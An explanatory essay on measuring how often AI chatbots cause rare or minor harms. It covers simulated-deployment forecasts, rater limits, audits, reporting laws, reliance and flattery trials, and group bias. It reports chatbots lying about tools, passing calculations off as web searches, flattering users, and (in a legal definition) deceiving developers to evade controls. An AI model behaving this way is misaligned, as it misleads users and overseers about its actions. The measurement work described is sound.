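OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across all models and categories was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The rate of lying about tools tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly, while a forecast of no change would have missed it. For fabricated facts, however, the old rate was a much better guide than the simulation.

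Williams and colleagues emphasise the direction of change. They compared the simulation with OpenAI's tests on hard prompts, looking only at harms whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the hard-prompt tests did so in 7 (54%). All 13 cases involved disallowed content. With the other categories included, for which no hard-prompt tests exist, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

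The difference comes from five cases that the simulation got right and the hard prompts got wrong. Three of them concern extremism. Every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the extremism prompts, so those prompts couldn't predict a change in either direction, and the team counted each tie as an error. This is a weakness of the hard prompts, but they predicted the wrong direction in only two of the five cases.

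A developer also can't know before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts were right in 16.

A simulation can correctly predict whether a rate will rise or fall even when its estimate of the rate is inaccurate. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the simulated rate of harassment rose from 27.5 to 38.6 per 100,000, while the real rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4, a much larger increase.

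The forecasts also had a correlation of 0.91 with the measured rates on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. A high correlation is easy to get here because some faults are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that just reuses GPT-5.2's rates. Forecasts that were all three times too high could also have a correlation of 1, because multiplying every forecast by the same factor doesn't change the correlation.

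The results don't support the team's main hypothesis that the simulation would beat this "no change" forecast. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, by a score that measures how surprising the real counts would be under each forecast. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the other 9. A simulation is therefore most useful to a developer when a new model behaves very differently from the old one.

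By the same score, the April forecasts did beat estimates based on the hard prompts, but the advantage was barely statistically significant after corrections (p = 0.047, where p is the probability of an advantage at least this large if neither method were better). The forecasts from before the release had a smaller advantage, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

Part of the correction shows why published rates are useful. A copying error put the registered GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the "no change" forecast look much worse than it was. The team found the mistake after seeing the outcomes and reported it, although the correction weakened its case.

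### The calculator error

The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model passes off sums as web searches. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The rate had tripled since GPT-5.2, but a developer relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear.

To find the cause of the forecast errors, the team had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again in the simulation. The model and the messages were the same, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment, which accounted for most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed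 this, but only another forecast can show whether the fix worked.

Change over time is another source of error, and it is harder to remove. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under the same model than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed its standing instructions to the models during these periods, which may explain some of the variation, and people's questions also change. A rate measured over two weeks in March may therefore be a poor estimate for May, even if the company hasn't released a new model.

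### Why agreement doesn't validate the rater

The same automated raters produced both the forecasts and the measured rates. If a rater makes the same mistakes on simulated and real replies, the forecast and the measured rate can agree closely even though both are wrong.

Suppose a rater catches 60% of false claims about tools and wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless replies. The simulation contains 5 false claims per 100,000 replies, but real traffic contains 50.

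| | True cases per 100,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 5 | 3 | 200 | 203 |
| Real traffic | 50 | 30 | 200 | 230 |

The forecast was wrong by a factor of ten, but the flagged rates differ by only 13%. Agreement between forecast and outcome is evidence that the simulation reproduces whatever the rater flags, but it can't show that the rater is flagging lies.

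The low rates limit the rater's possible false alarm rate. GPT-5.4 received 206.8 flags per 100,000 replies for lying about tools, so the rater can't have wrongly flagged more than about 0.2% of harmless replies. The rate for falsely claiming to be working in the background was 8.3 per 100,000, so the limit there is about 0.008%. But any share of the flags could be false, and the flagged rate doesn't show how many cases the rater missed.

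Williams and colleagues don't publish their raters' sensitivity or specificity. Readers would need those figures, or a human audit, to turn 206.8 flags into an estimate of how often ChatGPT lies about its tools.

### Faults that nobody has listed

Williams and colleagues also wanted to show that no new kind of misbehaviour had become common, so they calculated how rare a new kind could be before their search might miss it.

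They assumed that the search finds any new kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and that there are at most ten new kinds. They accepted a 5% risk of missing one, which allows 0.5% for each. A kind that occurs 20 times on average has about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. With 700,000 conversations, the threshold is therefore

20 ÷ 700,000 ≈ 0.00286%, or roughly 0.003%.

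The rule of three would give about 0.0004% for a sample of this size. The threshold is higher because the search needs ten cases instead of one and has to cover several unknown kinds of misbehaviour at once. The search found no new kind in GPT-5.4's traffic. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a new kind of misbehaviour just below the threshold would still occur about 2,900 times a day.

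The result assumes that ten cases are enough to reveal a fault, but the evidence for this is thin. The search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. But OpenAI reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misbehaviour in the study, so it was an easy test. A fault that looks like an ordinary reply might go unnoticed until the sample contained 100 cases. The threshold would then be about 0.018%, or 18,000 cases a day.

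### What outsiders can check

Outsiders sometimes review a developer's work by invitation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's assessment of one part of an Anthropic report. The review concerned severe risk, but its terms would matter just as much for a minor harm. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They expect future reviews to have different terms. A reviewer who sees only the report can test its reasoning but can't reread a sample of conversations to check whether the classifier was right.

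Public conversations allow a more independent check. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat in place of recent ChatGPT traffic. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

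Some errors were much larger than the average. In Sheahan and Carroll's companion study, which included more models, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the six faults most closely connected with tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error for deceptive and similar conduct rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but for concealed uncertainty it roughly tripled. A rater can hardly identify concealed uncertainty without evidence that the model was uncertain.

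Outsiders can use WildChat to compare models from companies that would never share their logs with one another. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat conversations to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag any behaviour it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations. The WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order. The researchers can't tell whether the rankings agree because WildChat picks up signs of serious misbehaviour or because Petri's scores mostly reflect ordinary faults such as invented facts.

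They also acknowledge that GPT-5.4, as the judge, may favour other OpenAI models. Using OpenAI's o3 as the judge instead hardly changed the ranking, but o3 could have the same bias. An outside group could repeat the comparison with judges from several companies.

Such a study can be small if the differences are large. To detect a difference like the one between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in lying about tools (65.0 and 206.8 per 100,000), an outsider would need about 10,600 replies from each model. But few WildChat conversations call for tools, so the outsider would first have to find more that do. And nobody has publicly checked whether rates measured on WildChat predict the real rates of other companies' models, because only those companies have the traffic needed for the comparison.

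### How social platforms report prevalence

Social media companies have published prevalence figures for years. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* estimates how often Facebook views are of content that breaks the company's rules, using a sample of views whose content reviewers judge. Its first hate speech figure, for the third quarter of 2020, was 0.10% to 0.11% of views. YouTube calculates a similar "violative view rate", which was 0.16% to 0.18% in the last quarter of 2020. Some of this content is severe, but the method works for any category that reviewers can recognise.

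Both companies count views because one post can reach a million people. A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, so a rate per reply already measures exposure. AI developers could copy other parts of the practice more directly, such as having human reviewers produce the same measure every quarter and publishing it.

Meta also had the accounting firm EY audit its figures for the last quarter of 2021, and EY concluded that Meta had stated them fairly. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires independent yearly audits of the largest platforms, including Facebook and YouTube. These audits test whether a company meets its legal duties, so they don't necessarily produce a new estimate of prevalence.

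An audit of this kind would be valuable for chatbots, because the auditor could examine the sampling and the labels without publishing any conversations. But it wouldn't settle which harms should be counted. Meta's figure covers content that breaks Meta's rules, so it excludes harmful posts that the rules allow. Similarly, an auditor could confirm OpenAI's 20 rates without noticing that flattery is missing from the list.

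### What the law requires companies to count

Laws on reporting AI incidents mostly don't cover minor harms. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and it has a similar rule for systems it classes as high-risk. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Minor harms such as a wasted bus ride fall outside that definition, even if they happen to 10,000 people every day.

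The definition also includes breaches of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, and the word "serious" doesn't appear in that part. So a small act of discrimination by an AI system might count. Flattery or giving wrong opening hours normally wouldn't, because neither breaches such an obligation.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets a higher threshold. Its "critical safety incidents" involve death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk. The definition includes deception only when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law does not cover a model that deceives a user about a web search.

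From July 2027, SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, will require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. This count concerns a severe condition rather than a minor harm. Operators must also describe their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts and use evidence-based methods to measure such thoughts. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish data from the reports.

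The number of referrals doesn't measure prevalence. If an operator reports 20,000 referrals one year and 30,000 the next, a larger share of its users may be in distress, or it may have more users or a more sensitive classifier. The count also leaves out people who needed a referral and didn't get one, so an operator that missed more of them would report a lower number. Stamatis and colleagues looked for these missed referrals in their audit of Ash.

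SB 243 doesn't require operators to report how many users they have. If an operator published that figure separately, readers could calculate a referral rate, but not how many people needed a referral and didn't get one. The law also requires operators to remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours, but it doesn't require them to count how many users become dependent on the chatbot or how often it flatters them.

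## Harms that no single conversation shows

An operator can't count dependent users by judging conversations one at a time, because dependence shows in how a person's use changes over months, and every conversation along the way can be good. Other harms exist only as differences between groups of users, such as slightly worse advice for people with certain names. Others happen after the chat has ended, or to someone who took no part in it. Even a classifier that judged every conversation correctly would miss all of these harms, because it would have nothing to flag in any single conversation.

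### A shift from 50% to 51%

Suppose many people ask an assistant which of two equally good-value broadband contracts to take. Without advice, half would choose contract A and half contract B. The assistant gives accurate reasons for whichever it recommends, but it recommends A slightly more often, and 51% of the people it advises choose A.

Both recommendations are defensible, so reviewing conversations one at a time flags neither. Yet if a million people ask, A gains about 10,000 customers whom B would otherwise have had. Those customers may be no worse off, but B has lost business for no good reason, and everyone could pay more if B eventually left the market.

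A comparison of two groups would reveal the shift. The developer could assign users at random either to the current assistant or to a version that describes both contracts without favouring one, and then find out what they chose. The formula for comparing two rates gives

users per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.51 × 0.49) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 39,000.

With 39,000 users in each group, the developer has an 80% chance of detecting the shift with a two-sided test at the 5% significance level. Detecting a shift to 55% would take only about 1,600 users per group.

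Finding out what people chose may be harder than recruiting them, because most will sign the contract elsewhere and never mention it to the assistant. The random assignment is also essential, because people who ask a chatbot about broadband may differ from people who don't, and comparing the two groups without it could show a gap that the assistant didn't cause.

### Reliance that grows over months

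Suppose a woman asks a chatbot in January for help with one difficult email a week. By June it drafts nearly all her messages, including birthday greetings to old friends, and she no longer likes to send anything it hasn't checked. Each transcript shows only an ordinary request and a good draft. Sharma and colleagues graded each transcript separately, so their method would have missed her growing reliance on the chatbot.

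Average use can also hide a small group of users whose use rises sharply. Suppose 1,000 users each start with four conversations of a given kind a week. Six months later, 950 average 3.5 a week and the other 50 average 13.5. The overall average is still four. The developer can find the 50 only by linking each user's conversations over time.

An average can also rise when nobody's habits have changed. If existing users seek personal advice in 10% of their conversations, and an equal number of equally active newcomers do so in 20%, the overall share rises to 15%. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found this pattern among users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They followed 11,905 users through 812,650 conversations in 2024, and separately sampled about 1,000 conversations a day from all users. Changes in the daily samples were about three times as large as changes within individuals,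 mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. The study measured features such as message complexity, not harm, but a developer who saw signs of reliance increasing in its daily samples would also have to rule out the arrival of new users as the cause.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab linked conversations to look for emotional reliance, which can be more serious than the minor harms discussed here. They ran automated classifiers on more than three million conversations. They also selected people who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day, and followed them over three months. About 6,000 of these users held most of their conversations in English.

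For each user, the team calculated the share of each day's conversations that triggered a classifier for emotional use, such as one for pet names like "honey". They fitted a straight line to the daily shares to see whether the behaviour was becoming more or less common. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group of users had rising ones. Most users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a few triggered them in over half their conversations.

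Some of the rising slopes could be due to chance, because the team included anyone with at least 14 days of use. If 3,000 users never changed their habits, about 75 would still show a significant increase in a 5% two-sided test, and about 75 would show a significant decrease. A developer could test for this by checking whether users with rising slopes in one month also have them in the next.

Even a real increase has several possible causes. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether the model's behaviour or events in users' lives had caused the increases. The model may also have changed during the study. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which followed participants' conversations over time, reports that ChatGPT's tendency to present itself as human-like doubled over the period. A user who becomes more affectionate may be responding to a warmer model or to an event in their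 own life, such as a divorce.

### What randomised trials add

Random assignment separates the effect of the model from the effect of the divorce, because divorces should be about equally common in every group. OpenAI and MIT therefore also ran a randomized trial, in which they asked 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of these, 981 completed the trial. It had nine groups, one for each combination of mode (text, neutral voice or more engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, impersonal or open-ended).

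Phang and colleagues' early summary reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. The revised abstract of the full paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effects. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may chat more.

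The trial could also have missed small effects. With about 327 people in each of the three modes, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ from the average), before any adjustment for people's starting scores. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the trial also couldn't show whether using it at all made people lonelier.

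A newer and larger trial did find a slow effect of flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. At the end, the flattered group rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of about 0.20 standard deviations. The two groups spent about the same time with other people.

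Reading the chats would not have revealed this effect. The flattered participants found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterward, so they would probably have rated those conversations highly. The AI kept no memory between conversations, so the effect didn't depend on it remembering anyone. But the finding needs repeating, because the researchers had preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure.

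The comparison group determines what a trial can show. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a neutral one, which tells a developer what changing the model might achieve. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, instead tested the effect of having personal conversations with AI. They asked French adults to have at least one a day for 28 days, using an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, gives the sample as 12,365 people, half in each group. The people assigned to AI conversations became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, and ate dinner alone more often. Many of them might never have confided in a chatbot unprompted, so the effect on people who choose to do so could differ.

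*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a smaller trial that found no such harm. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games, and the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or social health. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.41 standard deviations, twice the size of the effect of flattery, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 would take about 390 people per group. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a large effect, but it could easily have missed a small one.

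An effect seen in a single session can also shrink with repeated use. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered a model's internal calculations to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and encouraging a relationship. They had 2,028 people in the UK each talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. On a 100-point scale, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth.

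Meanwhile, participants became sadder about ending their conversations, by about two points a week, and the increase was steeper with the warmer versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, so it may partly reflect that participants were about to lose access. A developer who tested only first conversations would have overestimated how much people liked the warm versions and missed the growing attachment.

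### Differences between groups of users

A harm can also be invisible because each reply is reasonable and only the pattern across users is unfair. Suppose people ask an assistant what salary to request for a new job, and it suggests £40,000 on average to users with one set of names and £39,600 to equally qualified users with another set. A reader who saw only one reply would have no reason to object to £39,600. If suggestions typically vary by about £4,000 from one reply to the next, detecting the gap reliably would take about 1,570 replies per group.

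The developer can make this comparison by sending the same prompts under different names. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, did this at OpenAI for six models, most of which have since been replaced. They took the first messages of real chats and generated replies as though the user had, for example, a typically female or typically male name. One example is a request for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Either reading is sensible, but the replies would be stereotyped if women tended to get the first and men the second.

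A language model then compared the replies in each pair and judged whether they reinforced a harmful stereotype. Chatbots vary their answers even when the name stays the same, so some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. The team therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes, such as engineering projects for a woman and education projects for a man.

Suppose 60 of 10,000 pairs follow the stereotype and 52 reverse it. The net rate is 8 in 10,000, or 0.08%. But the difference between the counts varies randomly by about √(60 + 52), or 11, so these pairs wouldn't show that the model is biased. With 100 times as many pairs and the same rates, the difference would be 800 and its random variation about 106, which would be strong evidence of bias.

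For gender, Eloundou and colleagues found harmful stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs from random English prompts. Rates were higher in open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2% when it was asked to write a story, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. They found no significant difference in the accuracy or clarity of replies between genders or between the racial groups they compared.

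The researchers also searched for milder differences that emerge only across thousands of chats, such as simpler language for one group. These results are less certain, because people's judgments about which differences existed didn't always match the language model's. The model's ratings also matched human ratings less closely for racial stereotypes than for gender stereotypes.

The developer can't replay a whole conversation with a swapped name, because a different first reply might have led the user to write something else. Swapping names also misses unequal treatment triggered by how people write, such as weaker advice for people who make spelling mistakes. The developer could look for this by correcting the spelling in half of the prompts and comparing the replies.

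Sometimes the problem is that everyone gets the same treatment. Suppose a town has ten equally good restaurants and an assistant recommends one of them to 55% of the people who ask, and each of the others to 5%. Every recommendation is sound, but the favourite is now full every night and the other nine are losing trade. Swapping names wouldn't help, since every group gets the same advice. Instead, the developer can calculate how often two randomly chosen users get the same recommendation:

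0.55² + 9 × 0.05² ≈ 0.33, or 33%.

If the assistant spread its recommendations evenly, the figure would be 10%. The developer can make this calculation using only the total number of recommendations for each restaurant, without linking anyone's conversations.

### Harm after the chat, or to someone else

Some harms cannot be detected in the traffic, however the developer groups the conversations. For example, a man might believe that a builder damaged his fence, when a storm did, and ask a chatbot to help him write a one-star review. The chatbot writes a measured review that fits his account, and the builder loses a £2,000 job because of it. The man never learns of his mistake, and the builder may never have used the chatbot.

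Researchers can ask users later what they did after a conversation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a personal matter reported following the advice, compared with 60% of the control group. About 95% of participants answered the follow-up.

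Reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of GPT-4o's replies, and a safety filter blocked those replies before participants could read them. The follow-up tested whether acceptable advice helped, which the transcripts couldn't show. People who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the control group right after the chat and no different by the follow-up. The trial is reassuring about a single conversation with a filtered model, but it can't rule out harm from months of ordinary use.

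Longer follow-ups lose more participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, and tried to survey them again about a year later, but only 439 (37%) responded. The researchers corrected statistically for dropout, but any such correction relies on assumptions about the people who didn't respond.

Suppose that 236 of the original 1,182 users (20%) had become much lonelier, but only 59 of them replied to the survey, along with 380 of the other users. The estimated share would then be 59 ÷ 439, or 13%. If lonelier people were more willing to answer than others, the estimate would be too high.

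Results can also depend on which questions researchers ask. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Chatbot use predicted later loneliness when the researchers used a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Measures of dependence have a similar problem. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' own accounts of depending on AI didn't match some existing scales, particularly on time spent. For example, a student who uses a chatbot for only five minutes a day may still feel unable to write without it.

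A survey of users would not reach a builder harmed by an unfair review that the assistant helped write. Records kept outside the chat might reveal the harm, for example if a review website counts the reviews that businesses successfully dispute. The developer could have the assistant ask what evidence the user has before writing a bad review, introduce this change in 20 randomly chosen cities, and compare disputes there with those in 20 other cities. It would have to assign whole cities rather than individual users because one user's review affects a builder whom other users also hire.

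This makes the trial less precise. If cities differ a lot, thousands of reviews from 40 cities may give little more information than 40 independent observations. The same problem arises when many conversations come from one user. The website would also have to share its figures, but only a total for each city.

### Why the victims can't be identified

A trial can show that an assistant harmed some people without showing which ones, because some people's symptoms get worse over any few weeks, whatever they talk about. In Luettgau and colleagues' study, about 6% to 8% of people in every group had worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at the follow-up, including the group that had only discussed hobbies.

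Suppose an assistant's advice raised the share from 7% to 8%. Of every 1,000 people advised, 80 would get worse, compared with 70 without the advice. A trial with about 10,900 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. But nobody could pick out the ten extra cases, because all 80 would have the same symptoms. If the advice harmed some people and helped nobody, the chance that it caused any one case, based on the trial alone, would be ten in 80, or one in eight.

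The net difference can also be much smaller than the assistant's effect on individual choices. In the broadband example, the assistant may have moved 1% of users from B to A and left everyone else's choice unchanged. But the figures would be identical if it had moved 30% of users from B to A and 29% from A to B. Similarly, a trial could find no difference even if the assistant harmed 3% of its users and helped another 3%.

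Knowing that someone was flattered is an equally poor guide to how satisfied that person is. Average satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' flattered and neutral groups differed by 0.20 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the flattered group would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if flattery had no effect.

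Researchers can narrow down who is affected by checking whether an effect is larger in some groups, such as people who live alone. If the effect wears off quickly, they can also compare a person with herself by having her use a flattering and a neutral assistant in alternate weeks. This doesn't work for a choice made once, such as signing a two-year contract. A developer can therefore use a group difference to decide whether to change its model, but usually can't use it to identify the people affected and warn or compensate them.

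### Safety summaries

OpenAI already carries some information about a user from one conversation to the next for safety reasons. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about warning signs in earlier chats. A model trained for the task writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and doesn't use them for general personalisation.

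These notes deal with the severe risks of suicide, self-harm and harm to others. For example, a user might tell ChatGPT about a violent grudge in one chat and ask in another when a particular person leaves work. The question looks harmless without the context of the first chat. The notes don't cover the museum visitor's wasted trip or the woman's growing reliance on drafted emails.

In OpenAI's tests of risks spread across several conversations, the update improved safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The tests used difficult invented cases, and OpenAI again doesn't give the starting rates, so nobody can turn these figures into rates in deployed traffic.

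Extending the notes to cover flattery or reliance wouldn't be enough to measure how often they occur. A note exists only when a model has detected something serious, so counting notes would miss every user whose warning signs the model missed. Measuring minor harms also requires a record of ordinary use for comparison. Showing that a user's reliance has tripled, for example, requires knowing how often she used the chatbot before, and notes may expire too soon to show this. The possible extensions OpenAI mentions, biology and cybersecurity, also concern severe risks.

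### The conflict with privacy

To measure slow harms, a developer has to keep a record of the same person over time, which the safeguards in ordinary usage analysis are meant to prevent.

Supporters of linking can point out that nobody has to read the conversations. Phang and colleagues' software stored only category labels for each conversation, tied to an internal user number. Hicke and Tomlinson removed personal details automatically, replaced identities with anonymous codes and reported only averages over more than 200 users. Not linking conversations can also leave harm to users undetected. If a chatbot gradually makes people less able to write their own messages, they are unlikely to complain, and a developer that never checks for this will go on offering the same product to millions of others.

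Critics can reply that the labels are sensitive even without the text. A record showing that user 48213 triggered a "potentially dependent" label on 60 of the last 90 days is close to a medical note. It is also easier to link to a named person than a single conversation is, because someone who knows when a friend was in hospital or changed jobs might recognise her pattern of use. Someone could steal the record, or a court could demand it.

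A company might also use the record for purposes other than research. According to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI has confirmed that staff may review conversations that involve threats of serious harm to others, and that it may refer extreme cases to the police. This policy doesn't mean that research labels go to the police. But users who know about it may not trust a promise that a long-term record of their moods is only for research. They might then stop confiding in the chatbot, which would be a loss to them and would also distort the data.

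Differential privacy can protect the published results with little loss of accuracy if the developer publishes only how many users' reliance rose, fell or stayed the same. It doesn't protect the daily labels, linked by user, that the developer has to hold while calculating those totals. The developer can reduce that risk by calculating one trend per user and then deleting the daily labels, but it couldn't later re-rate users' reliance under a new definition.

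The case for linking everybody's conversations to study minor harms is weak, because a sample is enough. A panel of 80,000 volunteers, about 0.01% of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025, could supply both groups for the broadband comparison. Phang and colleagues similarly think that users should be told about experiments on emotional well-being and choose whether to join.

Volunteers may differ from other users, and people who are uneasy about their own reliance might be especially reluctant to join. The developer can check for some differences without linking anyone else's conversations, by measuring a harm visible in single conversations, such as false claims about tools, both among the volunteers and in a random sample of all traffic. If the rates differ, say 0.2% versus 0.4%, the volunteers are a poor guide to users in general. The volunteers could still be unusual in how their reliance grows,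 even if the rates match.
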